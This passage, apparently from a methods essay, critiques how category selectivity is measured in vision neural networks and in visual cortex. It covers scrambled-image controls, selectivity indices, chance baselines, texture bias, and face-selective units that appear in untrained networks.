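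Some results hold on any scale that preserves order. If the unit preferred intact faces to intact houses but scrambled houses to scrambled faces, its preference would reverse on every such scale. Exactly equal responses to the two kinds of scramble would also remain distinct from unequal responses to the intact images, such as 10 and 6, because the rescaling keeps equal responses equal and unequal ones unequal. But the equal responses must be well above zero. If both scrambles get 5, the unit does not distinguish them, whereas if both get 0, their values may have differed before the ReLU, as 7 and 3 did above.

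Experimenters who study networks have an advantage here because they can read a unit's value both before and after the ReLU. The value before it shows which features the unit combines, and the value after it shows what the next layer receives. In the example, the unit has no special preference for intact faces before the ReLU, yet the next layer receives a signal only when an intact face appears. Lu and Wang analysed only the values after each ReLU because they considered these more biologically plausible and more meaningful for assessing selectivity. That is a sensible choice for studying what units pass on, but it means that a floor effect could explain any low response to the scrambles.

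### How scrambles inflate the selectivity index

A significant t-test does not show how strong a preference is. For that, Lu and Wang computed a *category selectivity index*:

CSI = (P − N) / (P + N) × 100%

P is the average response to the unit's preferred category, and N is the average response to all the other sets, including the scrambles. A score of zero means the unit has no preference, and 100% means it responds only to its preferred category.

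Suppose a unit responds 10 to faces, 6 to each of bodies, scenes and words, and 0 to scrambled images. Without the scrambled images, N is 6 and the index is 4/16, or 25%. Including them lowers N to (6 + 6 + 6 + 0)/4 = 4.5 and raises the index to 5.5/14.5, or 38%. Including two sets of scrambled images, as in the first version, would raise it to 47%. The unit distinguishes faces from bodies, scenes and words equally well in all three cases. The simple remedy is to leave the scrambled images out of N and report the responses to them separately.

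The index is only partly independent of layer, although Lu and Wang call it layer-independent. Doubling a unit's responses from 10 and 6 to 20 and 12 leaves the index at 25%, but adding 4 to each original response, giving 14 and 10, lowers it to 17%. A layer, or a whole network, with a higher resting level of activity will therefore seem less selective.

This complicates their main comparison. They found that CLIP had more selective units than ResNet-50 but that ResNet-50's units had the higher index in many layers, and concluded that language learning increases the number of selective units while making each less specific. The two measures can also differ for simpler reasons. A unit that responds 10 to faces and 9 to everything else, with a standard deviation of 1, passes the t-tests with 40 images per set, but its index is only 5%. A unit that responds 20 to two of the 40 faces and 0 to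 every other image has an index of 100% but fails the t-tests, with a t of only about 1.4. A network whose units are active for more images could thus show CLIP's pattern of many passing units and a low average index, regardless of how language learning had affected its categories.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* tested an index with the same formula on AlexNet. In one late layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9. These scores are high partly because many responses are exactly zero. One unit scored 0.92 for monarch butterflies, and its response was zero for nearly 600,000 of the roughly 720,000 photographs. Its average response to monarchs was 39, so its average for everything else must have been about 1.6. But it also did not respond to 72 of the 1,241 monarchs. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from other photographs, more than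 99% of the photographs above it showed something else.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the photographs. The same threshold would be right about 91% of the time in a set where half the pictures were monarchs. Still, the paper is right to advise experimenters to report how many members of the category a unit misses and how many non-members it wrongly includes, not only a ratio of averages.

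A related measure, d′, divides the difference between two average responses by the spread of the responses around them. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* found 339 face units by comparing responses to faces and objects, and reports their face selectivity as d′ = 0.36. If responses are roughly normal with equal spread, a unit with this d′ would respond more strongly to a randomly chosen face than to a randomly chosen non-face picture about 60% of the time (chance is 50%). The paper also reports a very large t value of 27.4 across the units. This is evidence that the preference was consistent from unit to unit, but the preference in each unit could still be modest.

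### How many units would pass by luck

Lu and Wang tested 100,352 units in one layer, so some would pass even if none had any preference. To estimate how many, suppose every unit's response is independent normal noise with the same average for every kind of image. The revised design has four comparisons for each category, three with other categories and one with scrambles. With a two-sided test at 5%, each comparison would be significant in the required direction 2.5% of the time.

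If the four tests were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.025⁴, about 0.00004%, and the expected number of lucky units would be 0.04. But the tests all use the same responses to faces. If those happen to come out high, the unit gains an advantage in every comparison at once. Let z be the average response to faces in units of its own random variation. The probability is then

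∫ φ(z) Φ(z − 1.96√2)⁴ dz ≈ 0.00075

where φ(z) is the normal density at z, and Φ gives the chance that one other set's average falls far enough below z. This comes to about 0.08% of units, or 75 units for each category, nearly two thousand times more than the calculation with independent tests.

The chance baseline also depends on the number of comparisons and on whether the tests are one-sided or two-sided. Using five comparisons, as in the first version, lowers it to about 0.04%, or 42 units. Lu and Wang do not state which kind of test they used, and one-sided tests would raise the baseline to about 260 units for four comparisons and 156 for five. The smallest group in the first version, ResNet-50's 813 scene-selective units, is still about five times the 156-unit baseline, so chance does not explain these results.

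Real responses are not normally distributed, because a ReLU produces many zeros. Neighbouring units also respond similarly. This similarity does not change the expected number of units that pass by chance, but it makes them pass in groups, so the actual number can differ much more from 75. Shuffling the category labels among the images and rerunning the whole rule many times gives a safer baseline. This keeps the real distribution of responses and the similarity between units, and removes only the link with the categories.

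Splitting the images also helps. In the revision, Lu and Wang divided each category's 144 images into two sets of 72. Experimenters can use such a split to choose units with one set and measure them with the other. This matters because when units are chosen for a high response to certain faces, part of that response is due to chance with those particular faces. Requiring a unit to pass in both sets would be stricter, and on the assumptions above, pure noise would then produce only about 0.06 passing units per category.

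These precautions protect only against noise. The baseline's null hypothesis is that a unit responds in the same way to faces, bodies, scenes, words and scrambles, which is false for any unit sensitive to a feature that differs between those sets. A perfectly reliable roundness detector would pass in both halves, and again with a thousand new faces. Exceeding the baseline therefore shows that a unit responds reliably to some visual difference between the sets, but not that it responds to meaning. Units in networks with random weights can also exceed it.

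The proportion of units counted as selective also depends on how many images the experimenter uses, because weaker preferences reach significance when there are more images. With 40 images in each set, a difference between two averages becomes significant at about 0.44 standard deviations. With 72 images the threshold is 0.33, and with 144 it is 0.23. At a difference of 0.33, a unit responds more strongly to a random face than to a random image from the other set just 59% of the time. A result such as "2.2% of units are face-selective" therefore depends on the test as well as the network, and proportions from tests of different sizes are not directly comparable.

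### Scrambled images may weaken almost every response

A more basic problem with comparing intact and scrambled images is that a trained network's filters are tuned to combinations of features that occur in photographs. Scrambling breaks up many of these combinations and produces images unlike any the network was trained on. Units tuned to guitars, wheels, fur or faces may therefore all respond less to scrambled images, so a weaker response in face units need not reveal anything particular about faces.

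The bright-spot detector was a small example of this. Most features that a trained unit might detect, such as a corner or a strand of hair, also depend on aligned waves.

Direct evidence from networks is lacking, but the FFA provides a suggestive case. Rossion and colleagues found that it responded more to cars than to scrambled cars. If passing an intact-against-scrambled comparison were enough to show what a region represents, the FFA would count as a car region. More likely, part of its drop for scrambled images has nothing to do with the category. (It could be a response to coherent objects in general, for example.)

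To find out how much of a face unit's drop is general, an experimenter needs units that are *not* face-selective for comparison. One way is to:

1. Choose face-selective units using half of the intact images and none of the scrambles.
2. Choose non-selective units with the same average response to those faces.
3. Show both groups the other half of the faces, along with their matched scrambles.
4. Compare the share of the response that each group keeps.

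Leaving the scrambles out of the first step is important because selecting only units that respond weakly to scrambles guarantees a drop in the selected units' responses. Matching the average response in the second step is also important because responses cannot fall below zero, so a unit that responds 1 to faces can drop by at most 1, while a unit that responds 10 can drop by as much as 10.

If the face-selective units keep 40% of their response when images are scrambled and the non-selective units keep 45%, nearly all of the drop is common to both groups, and the scrambled images add little to the evidence from the intact categories. If the figures are instead 10% and 80%, scrambling has removed something that the face-selective units especially depend on, though it could still be an oval outline. Lu and Wang report responses to scrambled images only for the units that passed their selectivity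 rule, so their results cannot distinguish these two cases.

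## Category information that survives scrambling

A scrambled control should carry no information about the category of the original picture. Experimenters usually check this by asking people to name the scrambled pictures. But a picture that nobody can name may still differ from the scrambled pictures of other categories in ways that a brain region or a network can use. One sign of this is that the FFA responded more strongly to scrambled faces than to scrambled cars.

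### Matching brain patterns without recognisable objects

Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, looked for category information across the whole underside of the visual cortex. They scanned 22 people viewing pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. Each person first saw globally phase-scrambled pictures, then pictures scrambled locally, window by window, and finally the intact originals. The participants' only task was to press a button when a red dot appeared.

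Another 21 people tried to name the pictures, and any correct information about the object counted as a correct answer. They scored 98.4% for intact pictures, 6.9% for local scrambles and 0.8% for global ones. With the local scrambles, they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so the few correct answers look more like guesses than recognition.

For the brain data, the researchers took each voxel's response to a category and subtracted its average response to all five. This gave a map of where each category produced more or less activity than average. They then compared each person's maps with the average maps of everyone else. If the cortex distinguishes the categories, one person's face map should resemble other people's face maps more than their shoe maps.

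This held for all five categories with the intact pictures, and again for all five with the local scrambles. With the global scrambles, maps of the same category still matched better overall, but bottles were the only category to reach significance separately. (A bottle's long vertical sides probably give it an unusual amplitude spectrum.)

The researchers also made a table of the similarities between categories for each type of picture. The table for intact pictures correlated at 0.88 with the one for local scrambles and at 0.53 with the one for global scrambles. These correlations don't show that intact and scrambled pictures of a category activate the same voxels. Suppose that maps of the same category and maps of different categories correlate at 0.8 and −0.2, respectively, for intact pictures, and at 0.4 and −0.1 for scrambles. The two tables would correlate perfectly, even if intact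 faces activated one set of voxels and scrambled faces a completely different set.

Coggan and colleagues saw this problem and compared the intact maps directly with the scrambled ones. The maps resembled each other. To judge how closely, the researchers estimated a *noise ceiling*, the best match they could expect given how much people differ, which was 0.48. Judging from the test statistics, the average match was about 0.25 for local scrambles, roughly half the ceiling, and 0.08 for global ones, less than a fifth of it.

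The paper concludes that the organisation of this part of the cortex reflects tuning for basic image properties rather than for categories as such. The local scrambles are fairly good evidence for that. The result did not depend on early visual areas, since the correlation between tables was still 0.85 after V1 to V4 were removed from the analysis. But local scrambles preserve an object's rough shape, so a bottle stays tall and narrow, and the shared patterns may reflect that shape more than spatial frequency. The global scrambles account for much less. The researchers accept that the unexplained part could reflect category, or visual features that scrambling destroys.

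Average activity would have been a poor measure of category information, because the region as a whole responded more to the global scrambles than to the intact pictures, even though the global scrambles produced the weakest category patterns.

### Later and stronger responses

Defenders of a semantic account can reply that a scrambled image may start a category response but only an intact object can sustain it. An EEG study by Coggan and colleagues at York partly supports this. They showed pictures of bottles, faces and houses for 400 milliseconds each and tracked when the pattern of activity across the scalp differed by category.

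| Pictures | Category pattern appears | Most distinct | Fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 ms | 150 ms | Still present at 800 ms |
| Locally scrambled | 80 ms | 110 ms | 400–500 ms |
| Globally scrambled | 100 ms | 190 ms | About 300 ms |

Responses to local scrambles matched those to intact pictures as well as the noise allowed until about 120 milliseconds, and responses to global scrambles did so until about 100 milliseconds. The researchers thought the early patterns reflected visual properties. They attributed the persistence of the later patterns to meaning, which they thought might act through feedback from later brain areas.

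One of their own analyses makes the break look less sharp. They trained a classifier on responses to intact pictures and tested it on responses to local scrambles, and vice versa. Classification beat chance for 40% of the time the picture was on the screen and for 49% of the 400 milliseconds afterwards. Some category information common to both kinds of picture therefore persisted after the picture disappeared. The researchers point out that scrambling also removes edges and other combinations of features, so a lasting response may depend on those rather than on meaning. They suggest that the brain may represent complex visual properties and the meaning they convey in the same way.

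The reply about timing does not apply to a standard image network, which computes one response per unit in a single pass, so only the strength of the response can be measured.

In monkeys, intact objects at first produce stronger average responses than phase scrambles. Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025) recorded 266 neurons in two macaques for *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*. Between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the neurons averaged 30.5 spikes per second for faces, 28.8 for other objects and 26.3 for phase scrambles, compared with 23.4 around the time the picture appeared. The increase for scrambles was therefore about 40% of the increase for faces. In the next 100 milliseconds, the averages for faces and scrambles were nearly equal, at 19.4 and 19.5, though the pictures lasted only 33 milliseconds, which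 may have cut the later response short.

In the same experiment, Toosi and colleagues filtered the scrambles into five bands, from coarse to fine detail, and grouped the neurons by which bands they preferred. The group whose responses rose towards the finest detail carried the most information about faces. A group's preference among unrecognisable pictures therefore predicted how well it would distinguish faces, although the two measures were uncorrelated across individual neurons. The convolutional networks that the researchers tested did not reproduce the group-level link at all.

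Searching for the images that activate neurons most strongly gives the reply better support. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes an experiment that used neurons' responses to steer two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and one that tended to produce objects. The advantage shifted gradually towards the object generator from earlier to later visual areas, so later areas seem to need something object-like for their strongest responses. But the generators also differ in design and training, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment cannot determine which difference explains the result.

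### Reading the original category from a scramble

Levinson, Podvalny and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, tried to decode the category of the original picture from brain responses to its phase scramble. They showed 25 participants faces, animals, houses and manufactured objects at such low contrast that participants reported seeing an object in 48% of trials. Participants also reported seeing an object in 28% of trials with scrambles.

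In every trial, the participants had to choose one of the four categories, guessing if necessary. When they thought they saw an object in a scramble, they chose the category of its original 62% of the time (chance was 25%). When they saw none, they were right 28% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Decoders identified the original category of the scrambles from activity in nearly every cortical region tested, including early visual cortex and the category-selective regions.

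This is direct evidence that phase scrambles can carry usable information about a category, but Levinson and colleagues made the scrambles from one randomly chosen picture per category. A decoder could therefore succeed by telling four particular pictures apart, without using anything that faces have in common. The York study avoids this problem because it used many pictures of each category.

The researchers also suggest that the brain infers a category when the picture is ambiguous. If so, some of the decoded information may have come from the participants' guesses rather than the picture. The researchers found no category information in most of the same regions when people failed to recognise a real object, which fits this idea. But the comparison is uneven, because the analysis of scrambles included the trials in which people thought they saw something.

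People can also recognise some categories from synthesised textures. Henderson and colleagues showed observers pictures that kept only a photograph's feature statistics and asked them to choose between two categories. Even with the simplest features, observers beat chance for some categories. They did best when the categories were broad, the objects were natural and the pictures were in colour.

### Finding the real object among its own features

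Besides the category information left in a scrambled image, there is the question of whether category-selective cortex responds differently to a real object than to a jumble of the same features. Jagadeesh and Gardner tested this in 2022, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*. They synthesised pictures by matching the statistics of network features, and could separately vary how complex the matched features were and how far they could move from their original places.

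People then did an odd-one-out task with a photograph of an object and synthesised pictures containing similar features in scrambled arrangements. They found the real object easily, even when the scrambled features were complex.

Jagadeesh and Gardner gave the same task to models they built from fMRI responses in people's category-selective regions, a model of the macaque inferior temporal cortex, and networks trained on ImageNet. None of the models could pick out the real object. The same models could predict how people performed when sorting pictures into categories, so noise does not explain the failure. The representations were good enough for categorising pictures but did not preferentially encode the natural arrangement of an object's features.

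Failing the task rules out a strong preference for real objects in these representations, but not sensitivity to how features are arranged. Suppose a photograph has three features in the order ABC, and its two scrambles have the orders BCA and CAB. A model that only lists the features represents all three pictures identically, so it performs at chance. A model that records the exact position of every feature also performs at chance, because each picture differs from each of the others at all three positions. A model can reliably choose ABC only if it treats the natural order as special.

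The cortex does seem to hold the missing information. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the cortical responses to suit each image, the result favoured natural arrangements more. They proposed that category-selective cortex supplies a set of texture-like features from which later processing can build representations of objects. Jagadeesh's dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), suggests that attention and engagement with a task select and combine these features.

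*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a similar result in monkeys, from an experiment that varied the shape, texture and pose of objects independently. A decoder could read both shape and texture from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, but it read texture more accurately. The experimenters then used the neural responses to decide which of two pictures matched a sample. The picture with the same texture was consistently a closer match than the picture with the same shape, and this bias was about as strong as in artificial networks.

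Groen, Scholte and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that neural networks predict human brain responses well because they capture the texture in pictures. To test this, the researchers recorded EEG from 57 people who viewed natural pictures, synthesised textures and isolated objects, and compared the recordings with features from five network designs. If the hypothesis is right, a network can match brain responses well without using the spatial arrangement that makes an object recognisable, so a good match is only weak evidence that its units respond to objects as people perceive them.

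The conclusions a scrambled control supports depend on which features the scramble keeps. A region can be face-selective by any ordinary test and still respond similarly to a face and to a rearrangement of its complex features. Phase scrambling would fail to reveal this, because it destroys both the features and their arrangement.

### Networks that recognise the pieces

Researchers had suspected for some years that networks rely on local pieces more than people do. Gatys and colleagues had found that statistics that discard a picture's layout were nearly as good for naming objects as the complete VGG-19 network. Other researchers built *bag-of-local-features* networks, whose units each receive input from only a small patch. Such a network adds up the evidence from all the patches regardless of their positions, so shuffling them would not change its output if it could be done without creating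 seams. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) report in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* that these networks came close to ordinary ones on ImageNet.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) rearranged the parts of six black silhouettes (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) but kept most of the local curves. VGG-19 still had the correct label among its top five answers for five of the six. The exception was the shirt, for which its answers included "sweatshirt". People named only 23% of the rearranged silhouettes correctly after seeing them for one second, and 37% with unlimited time.

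The researchers also did the reverse, adding a sawtooth edge to each silhouette while keeping its overall shape. People recognised 92% of these after one second. VGG-19's top five labels never included the correct one, and some of its answers were curly-haired dogs.

The contrast is striking, but the test was small and somewhat favored the network. VGG-19 had already classified all six silhouettes correctly, and it was allowed five attempts where a person had one. Rearranging the parts also affected the network's output. On average, it gave the correct label a probability 2.26 times higher before the parts were moved. The title's claim about global shape is too strong for a test of six silhouettes.

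Farahat and colleagues found that how much arrangement matters depends on what a network has to recognise. They shuffled a network's internal features instead of the image to avoid creating artificial seams. They first trained a network whose units each responded to only a small patch of the image, for example 23 pixels across. They then passed its features to a second network that could combine information from the whole image, and tested the pair with the features in their original positions and with them shuffled.

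Shuffling during the test reduced accuracy only a little for colour photographs of animals but severely for line drawings, which have no surface texture. On ImageNet, the effect varied by class. The researchers concluded that networks learn arrangements, but only up to an intermediate scale, smaller than the whole object. A unit in one network may therefore keep its category response after tile scrambling, while a unit in another network with the same design loses it because that network was trained on sketches.

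### Texture and shape in recent models

The usual measure of these preferences is a *cue-conflict* picture, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The *shape bias* is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the pictures that the network labels by shape and N_texture counts those it labels by texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70–80% of trials.

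The shape-bias formula leaves out every picture that the network labels as neither the shape nor the texture. Baker and colleagues also tested VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes filled with the texture of another object. Its first answer matched the shape five times and the texture four times, which gives a shape bias of 5/9, or 56%. But the other 31 answers matched neither. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two labels, the texture label scored higher for 23 pictures and the shape label for 17. The same network therefore looks slightly biased towards shape on one measure and towards texture on the other.

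Recent work has also found faults in the pictures. The standard ones fill the background as well as the object with the conflicting texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the texture from the background increased ordinary networks' shape bias as much as training on stylised pictures increased that of other networks. Some of the apparent benefit of that training could come from ignoring backgrounds. The paper's alternative uses visual anagrams, which rearrange the same pieces into different objects. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the program that transfers the texture can also transfer outlines from the object that supplied it, so a network that appears to choose the texture may be responding to a shape.

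With those reservations, texture bias is common but not inevitable. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on a modified version of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. Standard networks relied mostly on texture, while those trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift without language, after training that imitates how human vision develops.

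Lu and Wang found that CLIP, which learned from captions, had more category-selective units than an ordinary ResNet-50. If learning from language makes a network rely more on shape, its units may lose more of their response when scrambling destroys shape. More units would then pass the scrambled control even if none of them responded more to meaning. The control cannot rule out this explanation, though it is only a possibility because shape bias describes a network's final answer, not its individual units.

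### Why survival and loss can both mislead

A unit that tracks a category perfectly may still respond to some scrambles, because they can preserve evidence of the category. Suppose a mix of smooth shading and fine hair-like detail appears in 60% of face pictures and 20% of other pictures, and scrambling preserves this mix but no other information about whether the picture shows a face. If faces and other pictures are equally common, a scramble with the mix has a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% chance of coming from a face picture, and a scramble without it has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 33% chance.

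A unit whose response always equals the best estimate of that probability would give nearly 1 for intact faces and nearly 0 for other intact pictures. Its average would be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.33 ≈ 0.58 for scrambled faces and 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.33 ≈ 0.42 for other scrambled pictures. The unit would respond more to scrambled faces even though it tracks only the category. An experimenter who took any preference that survives scrambling as proof of a low-level response would wrongly reject this unit.

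A unit's response to scrambled images is strong evidence against a category response only if it is larger than the remaining category information justifies. A unit that output 1 for every scrambled face would fail by that standard. Experimenters can estimate how much category information remains by training a classifier on the scrambled images. Asking people to name the images will often underestimate it.

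The opposite mistake happens when the scramble destroys the texture that a unit detects. For example, a unit might respond to the ring-shaped spots of a leopard, each about 30 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide. If an experimenter cuts the picture into 64 tiles, each 28 pixels wide, no tile can hold a complete spot. With 16 tiles, each 56 pixels wide, a spot fits inside a single tile at only (27/56)² ≈ 23% of positions. Phase scrambling would also break up the spots.

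The unit's response would fall sharply under all three controls, so researchers would classify it as a leopard unit, even though it would respond just as strongly to a leopard-print sofa. Testing it with a synthesised texture that kept the spots but not the animal would show that it responds to the spots.

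## Units that pass the control in networks that have learned nothing

To test whether passing a scrambled control requires learning, researchers can run the control on an untrained network. Its weights are random, so none of its units can have learned what a face is. If even one unit reliably responds more to faces than to other objects and to scrambled faces, passing the control is not enough to show that a unit has learned a category.

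### Face units in random networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, reported many such units. They gave AlexNet random weights and recorded the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer (256 channels at 13 × 13 positions). Their greyscale pictures, adapted from fLoc, showed faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They used 200 pictures of each kind to choose units, and counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five kinds (p < 0.001).

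Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units per network passed, or 0.58% of the layer. Luck with the particular pictures can't explain that many, because if the responses were pure noise, only about 0.01 units per network would pass at this stricter threshold, by the kind of calculation applied earlier to Lu and Wang's rule. The number of face units stayed much the same when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value. In the group's first report, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues had already found face units in an AlexNet with randomly permuted weights, using 15 other classes for comparison.

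The units also behaved like face cells in some respects. They responded less to upside-down faces and tolerated moderate changes in position, size and rotation. Their average selectivity did not differ significantly from that of 158 monkey neurons, although a test that compared the whole distributions did find a difference. A classifier that received only 465 face units told faces from other pictures nearly as well as one that received the entire layer. (The classifier itself learned from labelled pictures, so this shows that the units carry usable information, not that the random network could have used it.)

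### A partly circular comparison

Baek and colleagues wanted to rule out that the units were merely detecting parts of faces, so they compared intact faces with tile-scrambled faces and with face texforms. They gave the size of each difference as a rank-biserial correlation, r, which converts into something more familiar:

chance that an intact face gets the stronger response = (1 + r)/2

For scrambled faces r was 0.769, so a randomly chosen intact face drew a stronger response than a randomly chosen scrambled one about 88% of the time. For texforms r was 0.656, so the figure was about 83%. These figures seem to describe the average response of all the face units to each picture, and a single unit may separate the pictures much less well.

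The comparison with scrambled faces is partly circular, because the team chose only units that responded more to faces than to scrambled faces. With 200 pictures of each kind, a unit needed a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation to qualify. The team had 260 pictures of each kind and used 200 to choose units and 200 to report responses, so at least 140 of each kind must have served both purposes.

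This weakens the paper's further conclusion that the units respond to the whole face and not to its parts, because the figure of 0.769 is probably inflated. The problem does not affect the counterexample, because the units did pass a scrambled control, under a rule much like Lu and Wang's and with the scrambled faces that Lu and Wang's first version lacked.

The texforms are better evidence for that conclusion because Baek and colleagues didn't use them to choose the units. The units responded no more to face texforms than to non-face pictures. They also still preferred faces when Baek and colleagues tested them with four new sets of faces, including 50 held-out pictures and 50 computer-generated heads. The smallest r across these sets was 0.454, or about 73%. But there were no scrambled hands or chairs, so nobody can calculate the interaction contrast for these units or say how much of their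 drop is specific to faces.

### Toilets, sofas and monitors

Units in a random AlexNet can pass the control for household objects as well as faces. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, rendered pictures of nine kinds of household object from 3D models, with matched brightness distributions and phase-scrambled backgrounds. To count as selective for toilets, a unit had to respond significantly more to toilets than to both the eight other kinds of object and scrambled toilets. Many studies of trained networks lack such a matched scramble.

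In networks with random weights, an average of 565 units per network passed the control for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. Units can therefore pass the control even when the network has no concept of the category.

The other six objects (dressers, desks, beds, chairs, nightstands and tables) produced far fewer units, about 32 each compared with about 400 for the first three. Cheon and colleagues attribute the difference to simple shapes. Baek and colleagues had found something similar in random networks tested on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Only 39 classes had any selective units, and the classes with the most tended to have simple configurations, such as the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Gazania-selective units also responded more to intact gazanias than to scrambled ones (r = 0.489) or to gazania texforms (r = 0.536).

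Both groups measured how tightly each class clusters in the responses of the last convolutional layer. In Baek and colleagues' version, a is the average distance from a class's pictures to the centre of the class, and b is the average distance between the centres of different classes. The *silhouette index* is then

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The index correlated with the number of selective units at 0.59 for the ImageNet classes and 0.62 for the furniture. No class with an index below 0.036 had any selective units. An index of 0.036 means that the centres of the classes are only about 4% further apart than a typical picture is from its own centre. The pictures in a class therefore need to produce only slightly similar responses in the random network for some units to be selective for that class.

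Some of the toilet units also tolerated changes of viewpoint. As a group, they kept their preference over a range of about 105°, wider than pixel similarity could explain. Cheon and colleagues traced this to the wiring, in which the most tolerant units happened to receive roughly equal input from several units in the layer below, each preferring a different view. So random weights can also produce a degree of invariance, which researchers often take as a sign that a unit responds to more than appearance.

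### How random weights come to prefer a layout

A small example shows how this can happen. Divide a picture into nine regions and call each one bright (1) or dark (−1). A tightly framed pale face, with two dark eyes above a dark mouth, might be

−1, 1, −1

1, 1, 1

1, −1, 1

Suppose a unit's nine weights are set by coin tosses, 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The unit multiplies each region's value by its weight, adds up the products, subtracts 5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. On average, one unit in 512 will get the pattern above as its weights. For the face, that unit's products add up to 9, so it outputs 4.

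Shuffling the nine regions can produce 84 arrangements of three dark and six bright ones. The sum is 5, 1 or −3 for every arrangement except the original, so the unit outputs zero for the other 83.

| Picture | Sum of products | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The face | 9 | 4 |
| The same regions shuffled (average) | 1 | 0.05 |
| The face upside down | −3 | 0 |
| A pale bowling ball with its three holes in the same places | 9 | 4 |
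| Another face, with dark hair across the top and beside the cheeks | 3 | 0 |

The unit passes the scrambled control almost perfectly, and even prefers upright faces, but its weights came from coin tosses. In a layer of 43,264 such units, about 85 would have this pattern, and as many would have any other pattern of nine regions, including whatever suits a toilet. (The count is only illustrative, because real weights are not all 1 or −1 and the units in one channel share a filter.)

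The threshold matters because it removes partial matches. Before the subtraction, some of the shuffled faces score 5, more than half the real face's score. Depth also matters. In Baek and colleagues' networks, only 0.008% of first-layer units were face-selective, compared with about 0.5% from the third layer onwards. First-layer units in AlexNet take input from patches 11 pixels wide, too small for a whole face, while later units combine many thresholded responses from a much larger area.

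A whole class of similarly arranged pictures, such as faces, can plausibly activate the same random unit, even though the face's exact position varies between pictures. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) cites two results that support this. The first is that a convolutional layer followed by pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, tolerates small shifts even when its filters are random. The second is a proof that networks with random Gaussian filters preserve distances between inputs, so similar pictures should stay fairly close together.

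The texform result seems to count against this explanation, since a unit tuned to a coarse layout should respond to texforms. But if Baek and colleagues' texforms used windows as large as those of Long and colleagues, an eye could have shifted across much of the face, so the texforms may not have preserved the coarse layout.

Units that have learned nothing can sort pictures by category because the experimenter uses labelled pictures to select them. From 43,264 units with random weights, the experimenter keeps the few hundred whose responses happen to fit the category. The labels affect which units are kept but not their weights.

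### What a second set of images catches

A tile-scrambled control compares pictures with a certain layout to pictures without it, so it can't distinguish a unit tuned to that layout from one tuned to the category. A second set of pictures changes the layout but keeps the category. The last two rows of the table show the two ways a new set could reveal that the coin-toss unit isn't tuned to faces. The unit doesn't respond to a face with different hair, and it responds to a bowling ball.

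Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) ran this check in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. Their trained AlexNet had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture. They used the fLoc images, 288 for each of five categories plus 144 scrambled images, to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. A face unit had to respond significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories and to the scrambled images, after a correction for the number of tests. There were far too few scrambled images to form a matched set, but every unit counted as selective had passed this control.

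Prince and colleagues then put an untrained AlexNet through the same procedure. In fc6, the first layer after the convolutional ones, 14.6% of the units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 35.7% in the trained network. The average t value was 6.6 in the untrained network and 13.4 in the trained one. If both sides of each comparison had 288 images, the mean responses differed by about 0.55 and 1.1 standard deviations, respectively. A typical untrained unit would respond more strongly to its preferred category in about 65% of random pairs of images, one from each side, and a typical trained unit in about 79%.

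The second set had 400 colour pictures, 80 in each category, with a much greater variety of objects than the cars and guitars in the first. Prince and colleagues repeated the t-tests on these pictures to see whether the units they had already chosen still had large positive values. The selectivity carried over in the trained network but not in the untrained one. They concluded that reliable selectivity for these categories requires training.

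This conflicts with Baek and colleagues' finding that their face units also preferred new faces. The most likely reason is that the two tests changed different things. Baek and colleagues list new sets of faces but no new sets of other objects, and a unit tuned to the layout of a centred, frontal face should also respond to most other centred, frontal faces. In every comparison, Prince and colleagues replaced both the images from the preferred category and the images from the other categories. They also tested a different layer and three categories besides faces.

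Colour could have contributed to the failure, but it is probably not the main cause. In a greyscale picture, the red, green and blue inputs are identical, so only the sum of a first-layer filter's three colour weights at each point affects its response. If the weights at one point are 0.9 for red, −0.2 for green and −0.5 for blue, their sum is 0.2, and the filter barely responds to grey but responds fairly strongly to reddish skin and negatively to blue sky. The greyscale responses used to choose a random unit therefore give little information about its responses to colour pictures. However, Baek and colleagues showed two of their new face sets in both colour and greyscale, and the preference for faces held in both.

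### Do trained networks have more of these units?

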